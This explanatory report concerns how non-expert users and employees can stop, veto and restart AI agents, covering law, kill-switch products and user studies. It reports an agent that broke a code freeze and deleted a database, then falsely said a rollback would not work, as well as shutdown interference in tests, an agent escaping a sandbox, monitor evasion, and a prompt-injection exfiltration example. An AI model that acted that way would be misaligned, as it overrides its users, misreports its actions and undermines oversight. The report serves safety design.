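Jason Lemkin had no chance to tell his agent to stop. In July 2025 the founder of SaaStr, a business for people who run software companies, spent several days building an application with Replit. Its agent writes software from descriptions in ordinary language, which is known as vibe coding. Lemkin knew the software industry well but relied on the agent to do the programming.

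He had ordered a freeze, so the agent was to make no further changes. Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day he discovered it had deleted a live database anyway. He asked the agent whether it had done this without permission during the freeze, and it confirmed that it had.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. The Stack points out that, according to Replit's own guide, a rollback would return the whole project, including the database, to an earlier state. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first. Then he tried the rollback, and wrote in a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database that "despite Replit itself telling me rolling back wouldn't work here -- it did." Fortune (2025) also reports that he recovered the data, but says he did so manually.

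The agent's wrong answer could have done more lasting damage than the deletion. Someone who believed it might have started over, or made further changes that complicated the recovery. The user was relying on the agent to tell him what he could still save, even though it had just acted against his orders. A layperson would be even more likely to rely on the agent, since the alternative is to search a technical guide during a crisis.

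Lemkin knew he was allowed to stop the work and had tried to do so in advance by imposing a freeze. But he saw no sign that anything was wrong until the data was gone, so a stop button would not have helped. The freeze was also only an instruction, and the agent did not keep to it. When he tried to impose another on 20 July, he failed, and he concluded that apps like Replit offered no way to enforce one.

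More programming skill might have helped Lemkin earlier, since an experienced engineer would probably have worked on a copy of the data. Replit at the time used a single database for previews, testing and the live application, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Lemkin said that the data was real but the application was only a demonstration. He still lost about 100 hours of work.

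Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company was automatically separating test databases from live ones, and NDTV reports that he also promised a refund, an investigation and a mode in which users can plan with the agent without risking their code. Separate databases limit what an agent can destroy before somebody notices, though they don't make it easier to stop. Limiting the damage matters more in a case like this one, where the user noticed too late.

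### Whose failures become public

Yue and Lemkin both had knowledge and contacts that most users lack. Yue's post drew nearly 10 million views, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenClaw changed its stop words within days. Lemkin got a public reply from the head of the company. A florist whose agent emptied a folder of wedding orders would probably have written to customer support, and the loss might never have reached a newspaper or an incident database.

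Successful stops are even less likely to be reported publicly, so these cases show how a stop can fail but not how often. They also over-represent harm that somebody noticed quickly.

Some losses are complete before anyone notices them. Landymore mentions an OpenAI researcher who says he lost $450,000 after giving an OpenClaw agent its own social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. A stranger asked the agent for money online, and it sent the stranger all its tokens. Yue had three minutes in which the right word might have saved some of her mail, and Lemkin could restore an earlier version of his database. A cryptocurrency payment normally cannot be reversed, so the researcher would have needed to refuse it before the agent sent it.

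## Law and company rules: who has the right to stop an agent

Yue and Lemkin did not need anyone's permission to stop their agents, but the clerk at the flower-shop chain might need it, because the agent belongs to her employer and stopping it may hold up other people's work. The European Union has passed a law that requires a stop control for some AI systems, but the rule does not apply yet and would probably not cover an agent that only pays invoices.

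### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, places most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, their providers (the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what an overseer must be able to do:

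- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure"

Article 14 requires the stop to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". For an invoice agent, that would presumably mean not leaving a payment half made. The article does not specify where the button should be or whether it must work without the agent's cooperation. OpenClaw's list of six stop words might count as a similar procedure, but oversight is not very effective if the user has to guess the right word. Providers can also dispute how much they must do, because they need to enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate".

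The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, which recognises people from a distance, for example on camera footage. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though governments can exempt police and border control. The organisation therefore cannot act if those two people do nothing, whereas a system with a stop button keeps running unless someone presses it.

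### Who gets the button

Article 14 gives these abilities to the people whom the deployer, the organisation using the system, assigns to oversee it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. An untrained clerk should therefore not oversee a high-risk system. A coworker who sees the system going wrong but is not assigned as an overseer gets no power to stop it, whereas the US offshore rule gives that authority to everyone on the platform.

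Deployers remain free to organise their own staff. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume it proves human oversight. But a chart showing that the clerk reports to the accounts manager doesn't show whether she could stop a payment run while he is on holiday.

The organisation itself must also suspend use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. It must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. It must normally keep the system's logs for at least six months, which could help an overseer show later why she stopped the system.

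Neither article specifies who may restart a system after a halt or prohibits employers from punishing an overseer for an unnecessary halt. The Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but an overseer can halt a system without reporting a breach.

### Which agents the Act covers, and from when

The Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definition of an AI system covers them, and that the high-risk duties apply only to agents that qualify as high-risk. An agent can qualify by being a regulated product, or a safety part of one, that needs an outside safety assessment. It can also qualify through its use in one of the listed areas, which the law firm Arthur Cox gives as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services,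 law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice and democracy. An agent that ranks job applicants for the flower shop would normally be high-risk, while one that files mail and pays suppliers normally would not.

General-purpose agents may be a large exception. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. Read literally, the guidelines would give the florist a stop control on an all-purpose office agent even though she only uses it for invoices.

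The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed areas and a year later for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, nobody can rely on Article 14 to demand a stop button.

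Systems already on the market when the duties start will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Developers update agents often, so how many stay exempt will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

The same regulation weakened a duty that covers ordinary agents too. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to take measures to support staff in learning about it. The old wording would have given the clerk a better argument for being trained to stop the invoice agent.

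### Consumers and bystanders

The florist is a deployer when she uses her agent for the shop, but not when she asks it to book her holiday. The legal definition, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reprints, excludes "a personal non-professional activity". If the agent were high-risk, its provider would still have to build the stop control, so she would probably have a button at home too, but nobody would have to train or support her. An ordinary personal agent, such as one that tidies a private mailbox, would normally fall outside Article 14.

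The European Commission's *Recital 13* states that an AI system may affect people other than its deployer. The Act mainly gives these people information. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and deployers must tell people when a system in one of the listed areas makes or helps make decisions about them. Since August 2026, transparency rules have also covered agents that interact with people. The couple whose wedding order vanished might therefore learn that they had been dealing with an AI agent, but they would gain no power to stop it.

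Other European laws fill part of this gap. The 2026 abstract of *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists several that apply at the same time, including the data protection regulation (GDPR) and the revised Product Liability Directive. The GDPR lets people ask for human intervention in certain fully automated decisions, and liability law can lead to compensation. Both are more useful after an agent has acted than while it is running.

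### The right to refuse unsafe work

A worker's legal right to refuse dangerous work depends on the danger rather than her job description, so she does not need her employer to appoint her. Countries differ in what she must believe about the danger and how far her power extends.

WorkSafe New Zealand, the national regulator, says workers may stop work if they believe it is unsafe or would expose them to a serious risk. They must tell the business as soon as possible and stay available for other suitable work. A trained health and safety representative can also direct other workers to stop, but must consult the business first unless the danger is serious and immediate.

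US law sets a higher bar. Federal rules protect workers who refuse imminently dangerous work only if a reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury and too little time to go through the usual official channels. A few industries have stronger rules. United Steelworkers notes that a crane operator must have authority to stop "whenever there is a concern as to safety".

| Who may stop | What they must believe | What they can stop | What happens before work resumes |
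|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand worker | The work is unsafe or exposes them to a serious risk | Their own work | Worker and business try to settle it, and either can ask the regulator for help |
| New Zealand safety representative | On reasonable grounds, that the work exposes somebody to a serious risk | Other workers' work | The same, and the representative can also ask for help |
| US worker | On reasonable grounds, that there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | Their own work | The federal safety agency can investigate, and the employer removes any danger it finds |
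| US crane operator | There is a concern about safety | The lift | A qualified person determines that it is safe |

At the time of the 2017 poll, Alberta law required workers to refuse dangerous work. A duty like this lets a nervous worker tell her manager that she has no choice, but it can also get her blamed if she carries on and somebody gets hurt.

All three legal systems forbid employers to punish a worker for a lawful refusal, but many Alberta workers reported punishment anyway, so the protection is weaker than it sounds. A worker is also safer under a test that requires only an honest belief than under one where she may later have to convince an official that the belief was reasonable, which is much harder for a non-expert. The crane rule suits non-experts best, because a concern is enough to stop the lift and someone with more knowledge then decides whether it can continue.

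### A stop-work clause that a union negotiated

The 2021 agreement at the Delaware City refinery goes further than any of these general refusal rights. It covers any job, task or operation that an employee believes in good faith to be unsafe, unhealthy or in breach of a safety rule. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The employee stops the job and explains the concern to a supervisor and a union steward.
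2. The supervisor assesses the situation with the employee, and brings in more senior managers and union safety representatives if necessary.
3. If they cannot resolve it, the department manager and the local union president assess it and report to the refinery manager.
4. If the work proves unsafe, management must tell the employee "and anyone else" not to do it until it is safe.
5. The refinery records the case in its reporting system, and a joint committee of managers and workers periodically reviews such cases.

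The fourth step addresses a problem found in the Alberta poll, where supervisors passed the refused job to a colleague. The union steward supports the employee from the start, so she doesn't have to argue alone with the person who wants the work done. Everyone receives training each year, and the company and union distribute wallet cards that explain the right.

At Delaware City, management still largely decides when to restart. An agreement at Chevron Phillips Chemical gives workers more say, because work may resume only after discussion with the people affected and "consensus to resume". Under a similar rule for an invoice agent, head office might need the clerk's agreement before switching it back on. One unreasonable clerk could then hold up every supplier's payment, so the company would need a way to resolve a deadlock.

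The United Steelworkers union has an interest in recommending negotiated clauses, and it acknowledges that few studies of stop-work programmes exist in the United States. The clauses show what an employer can agree to, but the union's guide gives no figures on whether employees at Delaware City stop more unsafe jobs as a result.

### When the harm is money, or falls on someone else

None of the refusal laws would help the clerk who halts an agent because she suspects it is about to pay a fraudster, since they cover only threats to health and safety. Her employer could treat the halt like any other decision to hold up a payment, and in many places could discipline her if it disagreed.

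Refusal laws cover work done by people, not software, so they fit badly even when an agent does create a physical danger. Suppose the chain uses an agent to plan deliveries, and it gives one driver a 16-hour shift. The driver could refuse to drive, and a trained representative in New Zealand could direct other drivers to stop as well. Neither would gain the right to halt the agent, which could keep assigning dangerous shifts at every other branch.

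The Delaware City agreement is slightly broader because it covers harm to the environment and damage to the plant. An employer could adapt it for agents by adding loss of money, loss of data and harm to customers. The employer might also borrow from a voluntary 2019 US safety standard, which calls for policies that let workers stop when they are "uncertain about job safety" or unfamiliar with the situation. A clerk who does not understand what the agent is doing would meet that test without proving anything about the payment.

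The AI Act covers some harm that refusal law leaves out. It is meant partly to protect fundamental rights, so someone overseeing an agent that ranks job applicants should be able to stop it if it seems to reject older people, even though she is in no danger herself. Article 14 does not cover financial loss to the employer, so an employee who halts an agent to prevent such a loss would have to rely on company policy.

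### What companies promise

Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its AI models on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes it as a guide for model development from 2027. Under the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (Microsoft AI), models must accept shutdown and fail at a task rather than get round the rules to complete it. Microsoft invited comments on the draft in *Humanist AI in practice* (Microsoft AI, 2026).

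This is a commitment about how models should behave. It would help in a case like Yue's only if the order to stop reached the model and the model recognised it as one. It also gives a user no right against her employer, who could still forbid her to interfere with the agent.

A month later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, set out seven rules for companies that use advanced models. One is that an authorised person should always be able to use an emergency brake to stop a model in the middle of a task (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). Nadella also said that companies should not rely solely on the model makers' assurances (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI*). That is sound advice, though Microsoft sells software for managing and securing computer systems and could profit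 if companies follow it.

Much depends on who counts as "authorised". Nadella compares models to insiders who might make mistakes or come under an attacker's control, which is how security departments think about employees with access to sensitive systems. In many companies, a security department would give permission to stop an agent to a few administrators. They could stop a compromised model, but they would not be watching when an agent paid the wrong supplier, and the clerk who was watching might not have permission to stop it.

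Companies have good reason to restrict the control. OpenClaw's security notice in March showed that outsiders could halt somebody else's agent. A careless employee could also interrupt work across the whole chain. But a company can block outsiders from using the control and still let the clerk use it.

Under California's rule for oil refineries, in force since 2017, any employee, including a contractor's, may recommend that the operator in charge of a unit shut it down, and the operator may do so without asking management. Under a similar rule at the flower shops, the clerk could raise the alarm and a qualified colleague could halt the agent without calling head office. If that colleague had gone home, the agent would keep paying invoices until someone else answered the alarm.

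## Design: how to build stop and veto controls for non-experts

A developer could give the clerk a control that she can use safely without calling a qualified colleague. It would need several parts, because she may want to refuse a payment beforehand, halt the agent during a run, or decide afterwards whether to restart it. Researchers have tested some kinds of approval prompt on ordinary users, but for most of the other parts, a developer has to borrow from machine safety and other industries.

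### When to ask for approval

An approval prompt lets the user refuse an action before it does harm. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested three ways of deciding which actions to allow, with 113 people who had no professional software background. They all supervised an agent through the same simulated day, in which it attempted 18 actions, seven of them beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another relied on an AI model to review them. The rest set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

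Setting rules gave the weakest protection. Judging from Yan's figures, people who set rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60% for people who judged every action and 54% for the automatic reviewer. The rule-setters chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and they often agreed when the agent asked. Participants approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

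Few participants used "never" rules, so this is not evidence against them. The florist could forbid her agent to change a supplier's saved bank details and not have to think about it again. But the software would have to recognise every tool that can change those details. Yan also built a classifier for this, which matched human judgements of a tool's main action 90% of the time, so about one tool in ten might come under the wrong rule or none.

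The main objection to asking users to approve every action is approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. For instance, a user who approves running setup.py permits whatever code that file contains.

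*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that users may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep the work moving, rather than trust. A developer who makes the agent stop asking after fifty quick approvals could therefore remove the safeguard from the least attentive users.

Computer users also tune out security warnings. In a brain-imaging experiment published in 2015, Anderson and colleagues found that the visual response to a warning dropped sharply by the second viewing, and that warnings that changed their appearance held attention better. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which few people read or understood the permissions an app requested, and many accepted consent boxes that looked like familiar boilerplate. But people do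 heed some warnings. In a 2013 field study, Akhawe and Felt found that users clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing.

A developer can keep prompts rare by having the agent ask only before actions that are hard to undo, which Anthropic found to be uncommon among its customers' agents. The type of action, such as a click or a command, is a poor guide to whether it needs a prompt. Chen and colleagues point out that a click can confirm something destructive, and that a single command can do the work of many clicks and so cause more damage if it is wrong.

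Another way to reduce prompts is to let one approval cover a narrow range of later actions. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a system called ConLeash with 16 people. ConLeash reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its inputs. The florist might approve payments of up to $300 to one ribbon supplier, which is much safer than pressing "always allow" for all payments.

### What the prompt should show

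Hossain and colleagues give an example in which an ordinary permission prompt doesn't show what a file contains. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the user has no reason to refuse.

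The researchers tested four prompts on 80 volunteers recruited through social media. Each person saw one kind of prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
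| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the user reads that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. This consequence statement appears below her own words, "summary totals only", and she compares the two herself. A non-expert can do that without understanding how the agent made the file.

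Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of rearranging the same facts is less certain, because the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points had a plausible range that included no effect. The summary did not help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such actions whether they saw the log or the summary.

Neither this experiment nor Yan's measured approval fatigue. Participants made about a dozen decisions in one sitting, and a large share of the actions were bad. A clerk who has approved 300 harmless payments since the last bad one would probably read less carefully.

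The summary has to come from software that records what the agent did, since the agent's own account may be wrong. Hossain and colleagues built such a recorder and found that it detected 89.2% of 120 violations in simulated tasks. When it blocked actions automatically, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. For an instruction as clear as "summary totals only", automatic blocking may therefore be safer than asking a person. The person can then decide doubtful cases, such as an invoice that is genuine but unusually large.

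The software also needs to carry out exactly what the user approved. If the amount or recipient changes after the florist presses "approve", the software should ask her to approve the payment again. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts make clear whether she can undo an action. "Your bank cannot reverse this payment" is more useful to her than a label such as "high risk".

Refusing one action may not stop the agent from pursuing the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are built to look for another way to complete the task when a user denies permission. This is helpful if she objected to one website, but not if she objected to the purchase itself. The permission prompt could offer both "find another way" and "drop this task", so that she doesn't have to refuse the same purchase repeatedly.

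### Letting users edit the plan

A user can also correct an agent before it proposes any actions. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people edited an agent's plan for everyday tasks, such as arranging a trip or exchanging currency, and then took part in carrying it out step by step. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than today's models, so its error rates are a poor guide to current products.

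It still matters which parts of the work the user takes on. *Cocoa* (2024), which presents a tool for planning jointly with an agent, describes research that separated planning from execution. That research found that users could greatly improve an agent's performance by taking part in the execution, but that doing so was mentally demanding. The florist cannot follow every step while she serves customers, but editing the plan takes her attention only once.

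Even a sensible plan does not guarantee good work, so the plan is more useful for setting limits than for judging quality. If the florist writes "pay nothing over $500" beside a step, the software should turn this into a limit on the payment tool, because the agent may lose an instruction that exists only in the conversation, as Summer Yue's agent did.

### A stop that does not pass through the agent

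Developers can build an independent stop path by cutting the agent off at any of several points, and each leaves something running:

| What the stop cuts | What it prevents | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's program | Further steps by that program | Other programs the agent has started |
| Access to the AI model | New decisions | Commands the agent has already issued |
| Credentials and tool access | Further payments, messages or changes through those accounts | Transactions the bank has already accepted |

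A non-expert should not have to choose between these cuts under pressure. One button can make all of them, starting with the agent's credentials, because an invoice agent that cannot log in to the bank cannot pay anyone. The agent needs its own login, because cutting off a shared one would also lock out the florist. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so the agent should have no access to the software behind the button.

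ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires a control that works at all times, takes a single action to operate and overrides every other function. The control is red, usually on a yellow background, so that people can find it without instructions. The equivalent for an agent would be a stop button in the same place on every screen, including the phone the florist carries around the shop.

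The standard allows two kinds of stop. One cuts power immediately, and the other brings the machine to a controlled halt first. A software stop needs the same choice, because cutting an agent off between two linked actions can cause harm. Temporal sells software for managing multi-step processes, and its page *See what’s happening. Control what happens next* gives the example of a flower order whose payment has succeeded but whose fulfilment has not started. If the agent is halted then, the customer has paid for flowers that nobody is preparing.

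A controlled stop could give the payment software ten seconds to finish or cancel the current transaction, then block access whether or not the software had succeeded. This process would not involve the agent's model. Afterwards, the florist would see three lists: payments made, payments cancelled and payments whose status the bank has not confirmed. The florist needs the last list because someone who assumes that a payment failed may send it again.

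ISO 13850 also treats the emergency stop as a backup to guards and other protection. A stop button likewise shouldn't be the only protection against an agent that can empty a bank account in two seconds, since no person will reach it in time. A daily spending limit would do more good.

### Who can press today's kill switches

Several companies have built independent stops, but mainly for security staff. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research workloads and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the system marks the job as ended when it receives a stop order, and the software that runs the model rejects the job's next request. The delay occurs because that software stores permissions briefly before rechecking them. OpenAI wants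 to make the stop immediate.

CrowdStrike, a security company, launched its AI Kill Switch in November 2026. In a press release quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), it promises that an authorised administrator can end an agent where it runs, block it from launching again and cut off its network access. However, EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that the launch version could cut an agent off from its AI model, but controls over computers, identities, apps and browsers were still to come. CrowdStrike (2026) describes control over model access as the foundation for wider containment.

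Salesforce's MuleSoft division sells a third product, Agent Kill Switch, which also blocks the credentials an agent needs. An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account (Scribner, 2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*).

| Switch | Who can trigger it | What it cuts | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Control Room | OpenAI, including its automatic monitors | Model output in research jobs | Within 35 seconds |
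| CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch | An authorised administrator | Access to the AI model, with more planned | "Quick", in the company's word |
| MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch | An operator | A request, session, agent or account, and its credentials | No figure in Scribner's account |

None of these descriptions includes a stop button for an ordinary clerk. MuleSoft's design would be the easiest to adapt, because a company could let the clerk halt one session and let only an administrator halt the whole account. A clerk's mistake would then affect one batch of invoices instead of every branch.

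A fast switch does not help until someone decides to use it. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a closed training environment and ran for two and a half hours. If the people in charge had needed that long to notice, cutting the final delay from 35 seconds to one would have made almost no difference. Automatic monitors can help, but they also miss problems. According to Scribner, 20 of 40 attacks that Anthropic designed to test its monitors went undetected in all ten trials.

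### Making a false stop cheap

A pause causes little disruption if the software saves the agent's place, its finished work and the reason for each pending action. When the florist resumes the agent, it should check whether anything has changed, or it could carry on with an outdated plan. For example, a supplier may have sent a corrected invoice during the pause.

Pausing an agent only helps if someone notices the problem while some of the harm can still be prevented. A delay before irreversible actions gives the user more time to notice. Suppose the florist checks her phone every two hours and her agent prepares payments at random times. If each payment waits ten minutes, she has about a one in twelve chance of seeing it before it goes out. If it waits until the next afternoon, she will almost certainly see it. A delay should therefore be longer than the usual gap between the user's checks,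 so the ten-second "undo" that many email programs offer would be too short for her.

Delays cost money when work is urgent. A florist who holds every order overnight may have no roses on Valentine's Day. She can avoid most of these losses by having the agent prepare invoices as soon as they arrive, since few suppliers demand payment the same day. She can pay the rare urgent invoice herself.

Rollback protects users who notice a mistake too late to stop it. The software can save a copy of files before the agent moves or edits them, and keep mail in a folder for 30 days instead of deleting it. However, Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research company Gartner quoted by Slashdot, warns that a kill switch is "an emergency brake, not a rewind button". It may not reverse messages the agent has already sent or transactions it has started.

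The screen should therefore tell the user in advance what they can restore, using information from the software that made the copies. Jason Lemkin's agent wrongly told him that a rollback would not work. If he had seen a list of saved versions with a "restore" button beside each, he would not have needed to rely on the agent's answer.

### What silence means

Many prompts get no answer because a busy user has not seen them or does not know what to say. The developer has to choose in advance whether the agent then proceeds or waits. OpenAI stops its own flagged runs if staff cannot clear the warning within 30 minutes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Control Room likewise blocks model output if it breaks down, until it is working again.

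Waiting is safer when an action is irreversible, but delay can also cause losses. Suppose a late payment costs the florist a $20 fee and a fraudulent one costs $500. If the chance of fraud is 1%, paying without an answer costs $5 on average, and waiting costs nearly $20. If the supplier's bank details have just changed and the chance is 10%, paying costs $50 on average and waiting costs $18. The average costs are equal when the chance of fraud is about 4%, so a single default for all payments would be wrong for many of them.

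A developer could let routine payments to known accounts proceed after the delay, and hold payments to new or changed accounts until somebody answers. Criminals could learn which payments go through by default and imitate them, perhaps by sending small invoices from an established supplier's hacked mailbox. A weekly limit on the total the agent may pay without an answer would cap any resulting loss.

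The controls also need a default for missing information. In the system that Hossain and colleagues tested, the recorder could report that an action was allowed, that it broke a rule, or that the evidence was incomplete. The software blocked the action in the last two cases. Treating incomplete evidence as permission would have let an agent act whenever its records had a gap.

### Who may restart the agent

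A clerk may halt the agent on a suspicion, but restarting it takes some knowledge of what was wrong. Under ISO 13850, releasing an emergency stop button must not restart the machine, only make it possible to restart it with a separate control. Likewise, closing an agent's warning message should leave the agent halted, with any automatic triggers switched off.

Companies differ on who decides when an agent stops and resumes. With CrowdStrike's switch, a person must approve both cutting off access and restoring it, according to *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents* (Subin, 2026). *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after new kinds of failure, then added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the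 user, who may let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

That last decision is the hardest part of the procedure for a non-expert. The monitor might have detected that the agent bypassed a restriction, and a layperson who wants her invoices paid has little basis for deciding that this was harmless. A second reviewer would help, preferably one who isn't waiting for the result. The biometric rule in the EU AI Act and the offshore drilling rule both assign the decision to particular people, though neither has produced evidence about AI agents.

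One reviewer with a good prompt can stop more unsafe actions than two with a poor one. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the short description approved 55% of unsafe actions. If two such people judged independently, both would approve about 30%, which is still more than the 24% that one person approved with the consequence summary. In practice, two people who read the same misleading prompt will often make the same mistake, and each may assume that the other has checked. The second reviewer should look at different evidence, for example by phoning the supplier on a number from an old invoice.

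A one-person business has no second reviewer, but the florist could ask her bookkeeper, or leave the agent paused overnight and look again in the morning. Neither is as good as having a qualified colleague available immediately, but both interrupt the urge to press "continue" just to clear the screen.

### Feedback and protection for the person who stopped the agent

The person who stopped the agent should learn what the reviewer found. A message such as "The supplier confirmed the new account, and the payment went out at 3pm" addresses the common complaint that nothing happens after a report. It also shows the user what a genuine account change looks like. Programmers found more silent errors after similar feedback, though researchers have not tested feedback on halts.

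When a halt turns out to be unnecessary, the wording of the follow-up message matters. A nervous clerk who reads "false alarm" may wait longer before stopping the agent next time. If she reads instead that the check took eight minutes and delayed no payment past its due date, she can see that her caution did little harm. The shop also needs to hear about these cases, because ten halts over the same kind of invoice suggest a fault in the prompt.

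Protection from blame is mostly a matter of company policy, but software can support it. The system can record the time of a halt and what the agent was doing without requiring a written justification, and it can keep the number of halts out of performance reports. If an employer needs to know who repeatedly stops the work, the system can provide that information for a specific investigation without showing every manager a ranking of employees by number of halts.

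### Preventing misuse without deterring honest users

An employee in a dispute with the shop could pause the agent every Friday to delay payments to suppliers. The software should keep strangers out, which OpenClaw's once failed to do, and limit each person to the agents they use or oversee. Staff who are already logged in would not notice either restriction.

Measures that slow the stop itself are less attractive. A password, a compulsory explanation or a warning about the cost would delay an honest clerk at the worst moment, while a determined saboteur would type whatever was needed to get past them. A cover over a train's alarm handle has the same weakness. The software can ask for a reason after the agent has stopped, with "not sure" as one possible answer.

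The owner can also reduce what a saboteur gains. If the shop can pay urgent invoices by hand while the agent is halted, pausing it every Friday causes little more than annoyance. Repeated halts with no apparent cause then call for a conversation, not an automatic ban, because the clerk may have found a problem that she cannot describe. An automatic limit of, say, three halts a week would prevent her from stopping the agent again in the week when it was malfunctioning most.

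### The case for more friction, and the case against

Many of these measures deliberately slow the user down. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this is necessary because overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. People lose practice at tasks they rarely do themselves, and they stop thinking about prompts when they approve them all day. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared to handle a machine's failures as the machine does more of the work.

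The paper adds a concern about training. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, tired users who approve everything will reward agents for producing confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries would make the next user's review worse still. Mitchell and colleagues propose measures in six groups:

| Group | Examples from the paper | What a small firm could do |
|---|---|---|
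| Strategic friction | Users record their own view before seeing the agent's, choose whether to see its output at all, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind | Ask the clerk what she expects an invoice to cost before showing the amount |
| Decision design | Set limits on what the agent may do alone, review related actions in batches, and let software check what needs no judgement | Review the week's ordinary payments together |
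| Behavioural monitoring | Track falling review times and refusals, plant known errors, and compare the agent's summaries with its logs | Slip in a fake invoice now and then |
| Training and exercises | Practise the task without AI, and learn to recognise errors and one's own fatigue | Process one batch by hand each month |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shifts | Keep approvals out of the last hour of a long day |
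| Role design | Give oversight to competent people who do not profit from approval, and reward careful review | Don't judge the clerk by how many invoices she clears |

Mitchell and colleagues base most of this inventory on research into other kinds of automation, and a few items are their own proposals. They do not test the package on people who use agents. They also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff may change their behavior just to satisfy the measure. For example, a clerk who knows the software times her reviews can leave each prompt open for 30 seconds while she looks at something else.

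They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. The second is that better explanations will be enough. They reply that people rarely study explanations closely, and that no display can prevent the fatigue of a long session. The third is that better-aligned systems will soon make oversight unnecessary. They reject this because safety rules require oversight now and users' ratings often favour fluent, agreeable output.

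A more practical reply is that friction defeats the purpose of delegation. The florist bought an agent to save time, and if she has to estimate every invoice, answer questions about her assumptions and practise by hand, she might as well do the accounts herself. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. Users can usually switch off a control they dislike.

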